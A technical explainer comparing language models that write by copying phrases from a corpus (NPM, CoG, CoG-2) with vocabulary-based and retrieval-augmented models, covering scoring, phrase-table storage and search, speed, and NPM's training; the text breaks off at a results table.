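# Language models that write by retrieving phrases from a corpus

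## Choosing words from a corpus instead of a fixed vocabulary

Most language models write by picking one item after another from a fixed list of words and word pieces. A smaller group instead searches a body of existing text for a stretch that fits and copies it. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "Hagios Demetrios is located in", followed by a blank. The paper's model, NPM, turns the sentence into lists of numbers and compares these with stored numbers for the words of a text collection. The closest match is in a passage about the Church of Saint Demetrius, which ends by naming the saint as patron of Thessaloniki. NPM copies "Thessaloniki" into the blank.

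An ordinary model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it needs four of them to write "Thessaloniki". A model that writes from left to right must predict all four correctly in order. The usual kind of fill-in model predicts one token per blank, so someone would have to specify beforehand that the answer is four tokens long.

### How a model picks a token

The list of tokens is the model's fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that several of the copying systems build on, has 50,257 entries. To choose a token, the model runs the text so far through an encoder, a trained neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). It also stores one vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector, which is calculated by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding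 up the results. The more the vectors point the same way, the higher the score.

The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities. With $h$ for the vector of the text so far, $v_w$ for the vector of token $w$, and $V$ for the vocabulary,

$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(v_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(v_u \cdot h)}.$$

If a vocabulary had three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Every token gets some probability, and nothing outside the vocabulary can get any.

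An ordinary language model can be seen as already doing a kind of lookup. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) makes this comparison for models that search a datastore, and *Retrieval Is Accurate Generation* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design as a matching network with two very unequal halves. A deep network computes the vector for the context, while the vector for each token comes from a plain table. The word "cheap" therefore has the same vector whether it means inexpensive or shoddy.

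Phrase-copying models replace the fixed vocabulary table with a phrase table, a searchable store of phrases and their vectors. A phrase is any run of one or more consecutive words, and the body of text from which the model may copy phrases is called the reference corpus. Each phrase is encoded together with the text around it, so "cheap" gets different vectors in a happy review and an angry one. Many of the methods for building a phrase table come from phrase-indexed question answering, in which a system answers a question by looking up a phrase in a prebuilt index.

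The word "nonparametric" in NPM's name comes from statistics, where a parametric model describes data with a fixed set of numbers and a nonparametric model's description grows with the data. A fully nonparametric language model selects every output from the reference corpus. It can still have parameters, as Min and colleagues point out, and NPM's encoder has 354 million, all trained. Training does not fix the possible outputs or their probabilities, because both depend on the corpus. NPM cannot fill in a blank without a corpus, and the same parameters produce different answers when the corpus is replaced.

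### Four ways of using retrieved text

Many language models retrieve text, but most of them still write from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest method pastes retrieved passages into the prompt. A more elaborate one feeds them into the middle of the network, as in RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021). RETRO cuts the text into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar chunks in a database together with the text that followed them, and lets the network draw on both through extra attention layers. It still chooses each output token from a vocabulary of 128,000, and Borgeaud and colleagues describe the approach as "semi-parametric". *The COUNT* (2026), a paper on word-sequence statistics, notes that retrieved text supplied as input uses up context and computation. Tracing the output to a source is difficult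 because the model can repeat a retrieved passage, reword it or ignore it, and the output looks the same in each case.

A different approach leaves the input alone and changes the probabilities. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a finished language model and ran it once over a text collection. For every position they stored the vector of the preceding context and the token that came next. When the resulting system, kNN-LM, has to predict a token, it looks up the stored contexts nearest to the current one (1,024 of them in the main experiments). Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it, with a weight that shrinks exponentially with distance. Votes for the same token add up, and the totals, scaled to sum to one, form a distribution $p_{\text{kNN}}$. The system then blends it with the model's own distribution:

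$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ a candidate token, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1 that Khandelwal and colleagues tuned on held-out text. The best value on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, was 0.25. With that value, if the neighbours give a token probability 0.8 and the model gives it 0.1, the blended probability is 0.275. Another token, with probability 0 from the neighbours and 0.4 from the model, gets 0.30 and ranks higher, despite the strong retrieved evidence for the first. Even when the token with the strongest retrieved evidence ranks first, its probability combines contributions from many neighbours with the model's own prediction.

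CoG, introduced in *Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023), writes a passage by repeatedly appending a phrase from a table of phrases in its corpus. Each occurrence of a phrase is a separate candidate, so a copied phrase points to one place in one document. The table also contains the ordinary token vocabulary, for when no phrase fits. CoG ranks these fallback tokens alongside the phrases by the same dot-product score, but they have no source document. In an example from the paper, CoG continues "The Dune film was released" with three copied phrases and three fallback tokens ("Before", "that" and a comma). The model of Cao and colleagues, which later work calls CoG-2, also keeps the token vocabulary, but it searches its phrase table directly, whereas CoG first narrows the search to relevant documents.

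NPM has no fixed vocabulary. It adds up the scores of all identical phrases in the corpus before choosing one, so an output can have more than one source. If "Thessaloniki" occurs in forty places, all forty can contribute to its score.

| Approach | What the final choice ranges over | Does an output span have a unique source? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text in the prompt or network (RETRO) | Fixed vocabulary | No |
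| Nearest-neighbour votes blended with the model's distribution (kNN-LM) | Fixed vocabulary | No |
| Phrases alongside fallback tokens (CoG, CoG-2) | Phrases in the corpus, plus a fixed vocabulary | Yes for a copied phrase; a fallback token has none |
| Phrases only (NPM) | Phrases in the corpus | It always comes from the corpus, but identical phrases pool their scores |

Of these systems, only NPM is fully nonparametric, and it fills in blanks. Min and colleagues describe using it to write running text as "nontrivial". CoG and CoG-2 do write running text, but both keep a vocabulary to fall back on, so they may not be able to give a source for every word they write.

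### Reasons for dropping the fixed vocabulary

The most intuitive reason to copy words from a corpus is to handle rare ones. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, breaks unusual words into many pieces (one Korean bridge name in NPM's examples takes twelve), and the model can get any of them wrong. Copying produces the whole name in one selection. There is decent evidence that a corpus helps with rare material in particular. Khandelwal and colleagues examined cases where kNN-LM's retrieved neighbours predicted the next word much better than the underlying model did, and found names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. They also tried blending in plain counts of short word sequences, which improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) by only 0.2 points. The full kNN-LM improved it from 18.65 to 16.12, so most of the gain came from its learned measure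 of which contexts are similar. But kNN-LM still has a fixed vocabulary, so these results support consulting a corpus but only weakly support giving up the fixed vocabulary.

The more theoretical reason is the "softmax bottleneck", an argument from Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Picture a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token, and in each cell the logarithm of the true probability that the token comes next. Call it $A$. A softmax model has to reproduce this table from one vector of length $d$ per context and one per token. Tables built from such dot products have rank at most $d$, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ basic rows. The softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row, and such shifts change the rank by at most one. So if

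$$d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1,$$

no setting of the parameters gets every context right, however powerful the encoder.

That result is a theorem, but whether it matters depends on the rank of $A$ for real language. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the rank is high, possibly as high as the vocabulary size of around 100,000, while $d$ was typically in the hundreds. They reasoned that the likely next word depends on fine differences in context. After "north", for example, "korea" is likely in an article on world politics and unlikely in a textbook of American domestic history. As evidence, they averaged several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank. Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small benchmark of the time, fell from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

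Later results weaken this argument as a claim about what models can express. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. If the token vectors lie around a circle, a context vector that points straight at one of them gives that token the top score, and lengthening the context vector pushes that token's probability as near to 1 as needed. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result to a fairly large number of top tokens, even when the output layer is random.

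Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the rank hypothesis directly. Izzo counted what came next after about 84,000 contexts in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models, and fitted the best possible approximation of rank 2,560 to the counts. The approximation came far closer to the counts than even the largest trained model did, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. The sample is a small fraction of the roughly 300 billion predictions made in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger samples.

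The remaining problem is with learning. During training, the error signal for all the tokens has to pass back through the same narrow output layer, and Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of its magnitude is lost there in five families of models. They also built a toy language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. A model with vectors of length 576 failed to learn it properly once the language had 131,072 symbols, although weights that solve the task exist.

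A phrase table avoids the limit on rank, even though phrase scores are also dot products of fixed-length vectors. Each word has many vectors, one for each place where it occurs, and its total probability is a sum over those places. The logarithm of such a sum avoids the limit for the same reason that the averaged softmaxes of Yang and colleagues do. Their work showed that a model can have this benefit without a corpus.

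A more practical advantage is that these models can be updated without retraining. Khandelwal and colleagues tested a model trained on Wikipedia on a collection of books. Adding a datastore made from other books lowered its perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47 without further training. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so the datastore closed more than half the gap. Min and colleagues tested NPM on questions whose answers had changed between 2019 and 2022, and replacing the old Wikipedia with the new one raised its accuracy from 2.9% to 17.5%. In the same test, T5, an ordinary model that received retrieved passages as input, improved from 3.0% to 20.1%. NPM did better on questions whose answers had stayed the same, but any of the four approaches can offer an updatable memory.

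Of these reasons, only traceability is specific to copying, because a copying system can show where its words came from, while a system with passages in its prompt can list the passages it was given. Cao and colleagues explicitly aim for traceability. Each retrieved phrase leads back to its original document, which should make the output more accountable. Lan and colleagues recommend quoting the original source, especially for long phrases, partly because copied text can lead to copyright disputes.

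### From copying the input to copying a corpus

The idea of selecting an output instead of composing it began with collections much smaller than a corpus. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) introduced a network for geometric problems, such as finding which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. The possible answers are the input points themselves, so their number varies from problem to problem and a fixed output list doesn't work. Networks at the time already used attention, which weights the parts of the input by relevance and blends them. Vinyals and colleagues left out the blending and used the weights as the probability of choosing each input point. They trained the network on sets of 5 to 50 points. On sets of 500, its boundaries enclosed 99.2% of the correct area, but only 1.3% of them were exactly right.

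*Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) applied pointing to language with a model called CopyNet. In its example, a speaker says "my name is Chandralekha", and a polite reply repeats the name, which a vocabulary of some 30,000 words probably lacks. CopyNet scores every vocabulary word in a "generate" mode and every input word in a "copy" mode, then puts both sets of scores through one softmax, so the modes compete. If a word occurs twice in the input, CopyNet adds its two copy probabilities. On an artificial task that required reproducing two random strings, CopyNet was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a network with attention but no copying. CoG makes phrases and fallback tokens compete in the same way, but takes its phrases from a corpus instead of a single input.

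Interest in pointers faded when the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, became dominant. Its self-attention can already look back at any earlier token, so a separate copying mechanism seemed redundant. Khandelwal and colleagues extended the lookup from the current document to the training data, and NPM and CoG then had the model choose its output from the corpus. In October 2026, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) revived the original mechanism by giving Transformers of up to 1.7 billion parameters an extra output that points at earlier tokens in the context. At the largest size, these models reached the final training loss of ordinary ones 1.25 to 2 times faster. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to the error signal having a second path back through the model that avoids the narrow output layer. Their models keep the fixed vocabulary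 and copy one token at a time from their own context. Godey and Artzi name copying spans and using external corpora as next steps. So far, the recent evidence favours adding a copying mechanism over removing the fixed vocabulary.

The main argument for going further is traceability, but the Thessaloniki example shows a difficulty with it. As Min and colleagues print it, with the middle omitted, the passage NPM found identifies Saint Demetrius as the patron saint of Thessaloniki but does not give the church's location. The answer is correct and a reader can look up its source, but the passage does not show why an encoder with 354 million parameters ranked it first. Does the source of a copied phrase explain why the model chose it, and how much capability must a model give up to have such sources?

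## How the phrases of a corpus are stored and searched

A text contains many more phrases than words, which makes a phrase table hard to store. Four tokens in a row contain four phrases of one token, three of two tokens and two of three tokens. For a text of $N$ tokens and phrases of up to $L$ tokens, the count is

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-L+1) = NL - \frac{L(L-1)}{2},$$

or very nearly $NL$ when the text is long. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Open-Domain Question Answering with Dense-Sparse Phrase Index*, worked this out for English Wikipedia. About 3 billion tokens and a limit of 20 tokens per phrase give some 60 billion phrases. With 961 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the table would take up about 240 terabytes (TB). The server they were planning for had a 2 TB disk.

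### One vector per token

*Phrase-Indexed Question Answering* (Seo, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2018) proposed a task in which a system must encode every possible answer before it receives the question. The paper's neural models represented a phrase by the vectors of its first and last words, joined end to end. Two phrases that begin at the same word therefore share the first half of their representation, and a table needs to store that half only once.

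DenSPI, the 2019 system, uses this to store one list of start vectors and one list of end vectors, with each phrase represented by a pair of pointers into them. That cut the 240 TB to 12 TB. If each half has $d$ numbers, a table of whole phrases holds about $2dNL$ numbers, while the two lists hold $2dN$, which is smaller by a factor of $L$. DensePhrases, which Lee, Sung and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Dense Representations of Phrases at Scale*, uses the same vector for a token whether a phrase starts or ends there, which leaves only $dN$. NPM uses this scheme too, while CoG computes a start half and an end half for each token.

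Splitting the vectors also saves arithmetic. The query becomes a pair of vectors too, and the dot product for the phrase running from token $i$ to token $j$ falls into two parts:

$$[h_i, h_j] \cdot [q^{\text{start}}, q^{\text{end}}] = h_i \cdot q^{\text{start}} + h_j \cdot q^{\text{end}}.$$

So $2N$ dot products are enough to score all $NL$ phrases, and the rest is addition.

A good start and a good end do not always make a good phrase. Seo and colleagues give the example "Barack Obama was the 44th President of the US. He was also a lawyer." If the question is what Obama's job was, "44th" is a good start and "lawyer" is a good end, so the system may return the whole span from one to the other. DenSPI adds a score for how well the two ends fit together. Removing this score reduced the share of exact answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from 73.6% to 71.5%. DensePhrases omits the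 score and instead starts from SpanBERT, an encoder whose original training included predicting the content of a span from its endpoints.

Encoding the corpus in advance also lowers accuracy. An ordinary reading-comprehension model processes the question and the passage together, so the question can influence the vector of every word in the passage. A stored vector has to serve all future questions. DensePhrases got 78.3% of SQuAD answers exactly right, against 85.7% for a SpanBERT model that processed both together. In one error that illustrates the loss, DenSPI was asked for the fifth-largest city in California and returned Oakland, from a sentence that describes Oakland as a "largest city". NPM, CoG and CoG-2 also encode their phrases in advance, so they have the same limitation.

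### Making the table smaller

Even 12 TB was too much for most researchers. Seo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, without seeing a question, whether a word was likely to begin or end an answer, and they discarded the vectors of unlikely words. They then stored each number in the remaining vectors in one byte instead of four. DensePhrases discards about 75% of tokens, keeps 770 million vectors and uses half a byte per number. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (Lee, Wettig and Chen, 2021) later used product quantization, which cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the closest entry in a small codebook. Seo and colleagues had tried this but found no setting that preserved accuracy. Lee, Wettig and Chen preserved it with the help of extra training that took the compression into account.

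| Method | Table for English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| One vector per phrase (estimate) | 240 TB |
| DenSPI, shared start and end vectors | 12 TB |
| DenSPI, unlikely starts and ends removed | 5 TB |
| DenSPI, one byte per number | 1.2 TB |
| DensePhrases | 320 GB |
| DensePhrases with product quantization | 69 GB |

Heavier filtering brought the last figure below 30 GB. These results, from 2019 to 2021, apply only partly to models that write text, because the filters learned which words begin and end the answers to factual questions. A model that writes also needs phrases like "was extremely well-received by critics", which such a filter would probably discard.

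NPM keeps a vector for every token. For an English Wikipedia of 810 million tokens, Min and colleagues report using 1.4 TB of disk and 70 GB of RAM. The disk space comes to about 1,700 bytes per token, while a token is typically around four characters long. At the same rate, a corpus of a trillion tokens would need about 1,700 TB of disk. Cao and colleagues list scaling beyond Wikipedia as an open problem for CoG-2 too.

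The table also takes time to build, about 20 hours on four graphics processors for DensePhrases. The corpus can later be updated without retraining, which makes these models attractive, and adding a document takes little computation because only that document needs encoding. But any change to the phrase encoder makes every stored vector out of date, so the whole table has to be rebuilt. DensePhrases therefore freezes its phrase encoder once the table exists and continues training only the question encoder. For the same reason, CoG-2 starts from the finished DensePhrases encoder and never changes it.

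### Searching without comparing everything

Finding the stored vector with the highest dot product is called maximum inner product search. The exact method computes every dot product. In 2018, Seo and colleagues could search about a million words per second this way on an ordinary desktop processor. At that rate, searching all of Wikipedia would take 50 minutes per question. Practical systems instead use an approximate index that skips most of the vectors.

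DensePhrases groups its vectors into a million clusters and searches only the 256 that best match the query. If the clusters were equally full, it would search about 200,000 of the 770 million vectors, or 0.03%. It misses the best match if that vector is in any other cluster. Rounding can also change the order of two vectors with nearly equal scores. Users can't detect these errors from the output, because the system still returns a phrase with a score and a source.

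Searching for starts and ends separately can also miss the best phrase. Suppose phrase A scores 9 for its start and 2 for its end, phrase B scores 2 and 9, and phrase C scores 7 and 7. C has the highest total, 14 against 11, but a search that keeps only the single best start and the single best end misses it. Real systems keep many more than one (NPM kept 4,096 in its classification tests). They then consider every phrase, up to a maximum length, that begins at a retrieved start or finishes at a retrieved end, so a phrase within that length is missed only if neither its start nor its end is retrieved. Because NPM adds up the scores of identical phrases, the cut-off can also lower the total of a phrase with many middling matches.

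### Three routes to a phrase

To explain why a model copied a particular phrase, we need to know how it eliminated the others. NPM, CoG and CoG-2 eliminate phrases in different ways.

NPM can search its whole corpus in the way just described, but for its tests of factual knowledge, Min and colleagues first narrowed the corpus with a keyword search. They used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. NPM then compared its query exactly with everything in the three highest-ranked passages. On LAMA T-REx, a set of sentences that each have a blank for a missing fact, such as "AVCDH is owned by ___", NPM scored 34.5 with the keyword search and 16.1 without it.

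That is a large drop for a model whose main idea is to choose from the entire corpus. Min and colleagues suggest two causes: keywords and learned vectors capture different information, and a search of three passages needs no approximation. Their comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate them. DenSPI, which adds a keyword score to its dot product, offers some evidence for the first. When Seo and colleagues set the weight of that score to zero in a search that began with the learned vectors, F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 35.9 to 16.3. They attribute this to entities that are close in meaning but have different names.

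Better training may remove much of this dependence on keywords. DensePhrases, which uses no keywords, correctly answered 40.9% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An extended DenSPI with keywords reached 16.5% after training on the same datasets. NPM's need for BM25 may therefore come from a weakness of its encoder more than of phrase retrieval in general, and Min and colleagues propose removing the keyword step in future work.

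A passage that expresses the right fact in different words may never reach NPM's phrase search. Seo and colleagues give the example of the question "What to do when you're bored?" A system that began with a keyword search returned passages about a song called "Bored to Death" and a tunnel boring machine. DenSPI, which also searched by vector, found a sentence about someone who enjoys drawing when bored.

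**CoG** also starts with documents, but selects them by meaning and keeps many more. It uses DPR, a retriever that represents a whole passage as one vector, to find the 1,024 documents closest to the text so far. In the tests of Lan and colleagues, these documents contained 950,942 phrases on average. CoG scores all of these phrases, along with its fallback tokens, but cannot use phrases from any other document, even if they would fit well.

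How much this loses depends on the length of the shortlist. In 2021, Lee and colleagues compared DPR with a method that scores a passage by its best phrase. The phrase method ranked a passage containing the answer first for 51.1% of Natural Questions, compared with 44.2% for DPR. The two methods placed such a passage in the top 20 about equally often, at 78.7% and 79.2%. A shortlist of 1,024 should therefore lose much less than a shortlist of three, at least for factual questions. The loss is harder to predict for running text, because a good continuation can come from a document on another topic. For example, a remark about a film's reception could come from an article on almost any film.

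**CoG-2**, which has no document stage, can search its whole table because Cao and colleagues first pruned it to 137,101,097 phrases. They parsed the text and kept only phrases of two to ten words that form a grammatical unit, such as a noun phrase. They also removed very common and very rare phrases. Every occurrence of a phrase has its own entry, so dropping the most frequent 1% of phrases in Wikipedia halves the number of entries. Fewer than five phrases remain per block of up to 128 words.

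With so few phrases, CoG-2 can store one entry for each whole phrase instead of keeping separate lists of phrase starts and ends. The search returns the 128 best entries, including fallback tokens. When Cao and colleagues varied this number from 1 to 1,024, average accuracy on question answering stayed between 30.0% and 30.8%.

The pruning matters more, because it removes candidates before there is any query. "Thessaloniki" is a single word, so it has no entry of its own, and CoG-2 would have to write it with fallback tokens that have no source. Removing the rarest phrases is also hard to reconcile with the argument that copying is most useful for rare names. The table leaves out prepositional phrases too, so CoG-2's pruning would have excluded the first phrase that CoG copies in the Dune example, which begins "in theaters on October 22".

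Cao and colleagues tested the frequency limits by restoring phrases that the limits had excluded, which tripled the size of the table. Without further training, accuracy rose on four of five question sets, with the largest gain on TruthfulQA, from 34.3% to 39.6%. It fell from 28.3% to 27.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The limits had therefore removed some useful phrases, and they serve partly to keep the table small.

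### Speed

Search makes NPM slower than a model of its own size. In a test of telling film reviews from plot summaries, NPM handled 7.6 queries a second, while RoBERTa, the ordinary model that supplied its architecture and starting weights, handled 36.4. NPM was searching a corpus of only 15 million tokens in that test, not Wikipedia. With Wikipedia and the keyword step, it handled 4.5 queries a second on Natural Questions. OPT, an ordinary model with 6.7 billion parameters, reached the same accuracy of about 11% when given retrieved passages, but handled only 0.12 queries a second. Min and colleagues had not tuned their index, and DensePhrases handled 13.6 questions a second over the whole of Wikipedia without a graphics processor, although on different hardware and in large batches.

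Writing a passage takes more searching than filling a blank, because the model must make a new selection for every phrase. Lan and colleagues found that CoG was still about as fast as an ordinary model. When it always took the top-scoring candidate, CoG wrote 128 tokens in 1.29 seconds, compared with 1.32 seconds for the ordinary model. When both sampled from their probabilities, CoG took 1.54 seconds and the ordinary model took 1.48. These times exclude encoding the phrases, which was done beforehand.

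Lan and colleagues attribute the result to the smaller number of steps, and their figures make that plausible. When CoG always took the top-scoring choice, 58% of its selections were one token long and the average was about 1.8 tokens. If those figures include the fallback tokens, CoG needed roughly 71 selections for its 128 tokens. Each selection would then have taken nearly twice as long as a step of the ordinary model, offsetting the time saved by taking fewer steps.

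Cao and colleagues later measured the same systems and got a very different result for CoG. The table shows the time each system takes to generate 128 tokens, as a multiple of the ordinary model's time. The sampling figures come from the CoG paper.

| System | Lan and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| kNN-LM | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| RETRO | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| CoG | 1.04 | 4.4 |
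| CoG-2 | not included | 1.3 |

Cao and colleagues attribute CoG's time to extracting all the word sequences from the retrieved documents, computing a softmax over them and the tokens, and sampling from the result. CoG does this with nearly a million candidates, and CoG-2 avoids most of the work by handling only 128. A setup that slowed down every retrieval system can't be the reason, because kNN-LM and RETRO did better in the later tests. The two papers also share an author and a laboratory, so this isn't simply a rival's measurement.

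But CoG had to choose among about as many candidates in its own paper, so something else must differ between the two tests. The later timing may have included preparation that Lan and colleagues had done beforehand. Or CoG may have copied fewer long phrases, because the later test took its texts from MiniPile, a mixed collection, and its phrases from Wikipedia, whereas the original test took both from Wikipedia. If fewer long phrases fit, CoG needs more steps and loses the time saving that had made up for its slower selections. Neither paper tests these explanations.

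CoG-2's speed also depends on how often it copies phrases. Cao and colleagues set a minimum probability for phrases, and lowering it lets the model copy more of them and finish in fewer steps. Lowering it too far makes the text worse, because a badly chosen phrase harms what follows more than a badly chosen token does.

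## Filling a blank with a retrieved phrase

NPM is the only one of the three phrase-copying models without fallback tokens, so its results show most directly what a model can do when every output must come from a corpus. But NPM fills blanks, which is a narrower task than the writing that CoG and CoG-2 do.

NPM marks every blank with two mask symbols, whatever the length of the answer. Its encoder reads the text on both sides of the blank and computes a vector for each position. The vector at the first mask symbol is the query for the start of the phrase, and the vector at the second is the query for its end. For "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___", the start query should fall close to the stored vector for the first token of "Thessaloniki", and the end query close to the vector for its fourth and last token. NPM gets both queries in one pass, while DensePhrases encodes each question twice.

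### Scoring a phrase by all its occurrences

NPM measures how well a query $q$ matches a stored vector $h$ by their dot product, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$:

$$s(q,h) = \frac{q \cdot h}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The search for starts and ends produces a pool of candidate spans, and NPM adds up the scores of those that spell the same phrase. Write $c_i \dots c_j$ for the span from token $i$ to token $j$ of the corpus, and $h_i$ for the stored vector of token $i$. The main text of Min and colleagues gives the score of a phrase $v$ as

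$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{i \le j,\; c_i \dots c_j = v} \left[ e^{s(q^{\text{start}},\, h_i)} + e^{s(q^{\text{end}},\, h_j)} \right],$$

and NPM outputs the phrase with the highest score. The appendix has a different formula, which adds the two similarities before taking the exponential:

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{i \le j,\; c_i \dots c_j = v} e^{\,s(q^{\text{start}},\, h_i) + s(q^{\text{end}},\, h_j)}.$$

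The two formulas can rank spans differently. Suppose one span has a similarity of 5 at its start and 0 at its end, and another has 4 at both. The main text's formula scores the first span higher, by about 149 to 109, while the appendix's formula scores the second higher, by about 2,981 to 148. The main text's formula therefore penalizes a span much less for ending in the wrong place when it begins in the right one.

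*Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (Min, 2024), a doctoral dissertation by the paper's first author, repeats both formulas unchanged. The paper's appendix explains the approximate search and the classification tests, so the appendix's version is more likely to be the one used for the published scores. Only the released code could confirm that.

Both versions score a phrase by adding up a weight for each of its occurrences in the corpus, so a phrase that occurs several times can beat the one in the closest passage. Suppose "terrible" occurs once, with a weight of 6, and "great" occurs three times, with weights of 3, 2.5 and 2. The weights for "great" add up to 7.5, so NPM outputs "great", although the single closest passage contains "terrible".

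One reason to add up the scores is that three fairly close matches are less likely to be a fluke than one very close match. But the result then depends on how often text is repeated in the corpus. If the document containing "terrible" were duplicated, that word's total would rise to 12 and it would win, even though the duplicate adds no information. The result also depends on how many matches the search returns. If it returned only the three closest, "great" would total 5.5 and lose.

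In the classification tests, Min and colleagues also divide every similarity by 5 before taking the exponential, which gives the number of matches more influence. A match that is 5 points more similar than another would otherwise weigh 148 times as much, but the division reduces this ratio to 2.7, so three of the weaker matches can together outweigh the stronger one. The nearest passage therefore can't be assumed to be the reason for an output.

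### Learning from phrases that recur

The encoder starts as RoBERTa, which already fills blanks from a fixed vocabulary. Min and colleagues trained it further on 13 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and news, using 32 graphics processors. Training took 100,000 steps of 131,072 tokens each, or about one pass through the text.

During training, Min and colleagues search the rest of the current batch for each blank, instead of the whole corpus. A batch is the 512 text sequences, of up to 256 tokens each, that the model processes in one step. Searching the whole corpus, as NPM does in use, would be ideal but far too slow, because the phrase table would need rebuilding after every training step.

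The training procedure only blanks out phrases that also occur in another sequence of the same batch, so that the model can find the answer there. In the paper's example, one sequence describes how the Seattle Seahawks reached the playoffs in 2010 with a losing record, and another mentions "the Seattle Seahawks" in connection with quarterback Russell Wilson. The procedure can blank out the team's name in the first sequence, because the model can find it in the second. It can also blank out "2010" and "to the". The procedure blanks out about 15% of tokens, and half of the phrase lengths it samples are a single token. To stop very common phrases from dominating, it blanks out the same phrase no more than ten times per batch.

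The encoder then has to bring the two queries close to the right tokens and keep them away from all the others. Let $P_s$ be the vectors of the first tokens of the phrase's other occurrences, $P_e$ the vectors of the last tokens, and $A$ the vectors of all tokens in the other sequences. For one blank, training minimizes

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{y \in P_s} e^{s(q^{\text{start}},\, y)}}{\sum_{y \in A} e^{s(q^{\text{start}},\, y)}} \;-\; \log \frac{\sum_{y \in P_e} e^{s(q^{\text{end}},\, y)}}{\sum_{y \in A} e^{s(q^{\text{end}},\, y)}}.$$

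This is a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for telling correct matches from incorrect ones. Unusually, it allows several correct matches at once. Suppose the phrase occurs in two other places, whose starts have weights of 3 and 1, and all the incorrect tokens together weigh 4. The first fraction is 4/8, for a loss of 0.69. If training raises the 3 to 11, the fraction becomes 12/16 and the loss falls to 0.29, even though the second occurrence's weight stays at 1. The model can therefore do well by matching the occurrence whose context fits best, and the loss does not specify which one that should be.

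The loss adds the logarithms of the fractions for the start and the end, which is the same as multiplying the fractions, so a good start cannot make up for a very poor end. This agrees better with the scoring formula in the appendix than with the one in the main text.

Repeated phrases can still mislead. "To the" can appear in both a football report and a recipe, but there is little reason for its vectors in the two texts to be close. Min and colleagues reduce this problem by filling each batch with sequences from the same document, grouping several documents only when they are short. Within one document, repeated phrases tend to have related meanings, and the incorrect tokens are harder to rule out because they come from the same topic. An earlier method used BM25 to group related texts, but a keyword index over billions of tokens would have taken a lot of computation.

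A drawback of the method is that a name that appears only once in its batch never becomes a training target. NPM's skill with rare names must therefore come from a general ability to match contexts, learned mostly from repeated phrases.

### From retrieved words to class labels

Many of NPM's tests require a category instead of a phrase. To classify a review as positive or negative, Min and colleagues add "It was ___." to the end and let the model fill the blank. An ordinary model assigns a probability to every word, so its probabilities for "great" and "terrible" can be compared. NPM retrieves words from matching passages, which may contain neither.

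Word lists solve this. The positive list includes "great" and "awesome", and the negative list includes "terrible" and "broken". NPM adds up the weights of every occurrence of the words on each list and chooses the label whose list has the higher total. If the toy corpus also contained "broken" with a weight of 2, the negative list would total 8 and the positive list 7.5, so NPM would label the review negative even though "great" would still be the highest-scoring word.

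In an example from the paper, a review reads "cheaper than an iPod". NPM retrieves "awesome" from a happy review of a cheap gaming headset, and the list turns that into a positive label. For another review that mentions "cheap construction", NPM retrieves "broken" from a complaint about a badly made item. RoBERTa labels both reviews positive, possibly because its vectors for the two uses of "cheap" are too similar. Their similarity is 28.0, about the same as the similarity between each use and the blank in its own sentence, compared with 15.9 in a version of NPM that retrieves single tokens.

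The lists came from *kNN-Prompt* (2022), which adapted kNN-LM to classification. Across eleven tasks, blending retrieved neighbours into an ordinary model raised its average accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 56.6%. Adding word lists without retrieval raised it by 7.2 points, and adding retrieval to the lists raised it by another 3.1. Retrieved neighbours cover only a few words, so the model needs a way to use near-synonyms. A person wrote or chose that way of grouping words, and it is not part of the corpus.

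### Classification results

Min and colleagues tested NPM on nine zero-shot classification tasks, in which the models received no labelled examples. The tasks covered news topics, opinions in reviews, and whether one sentence follows from another. NPM searched a corpus suited to each task, such as 62 million tokens of Amazon and film reviews for judging opinions.

| Model | Size relative to NPM | Average accuracy (%) |
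|---|---|---|
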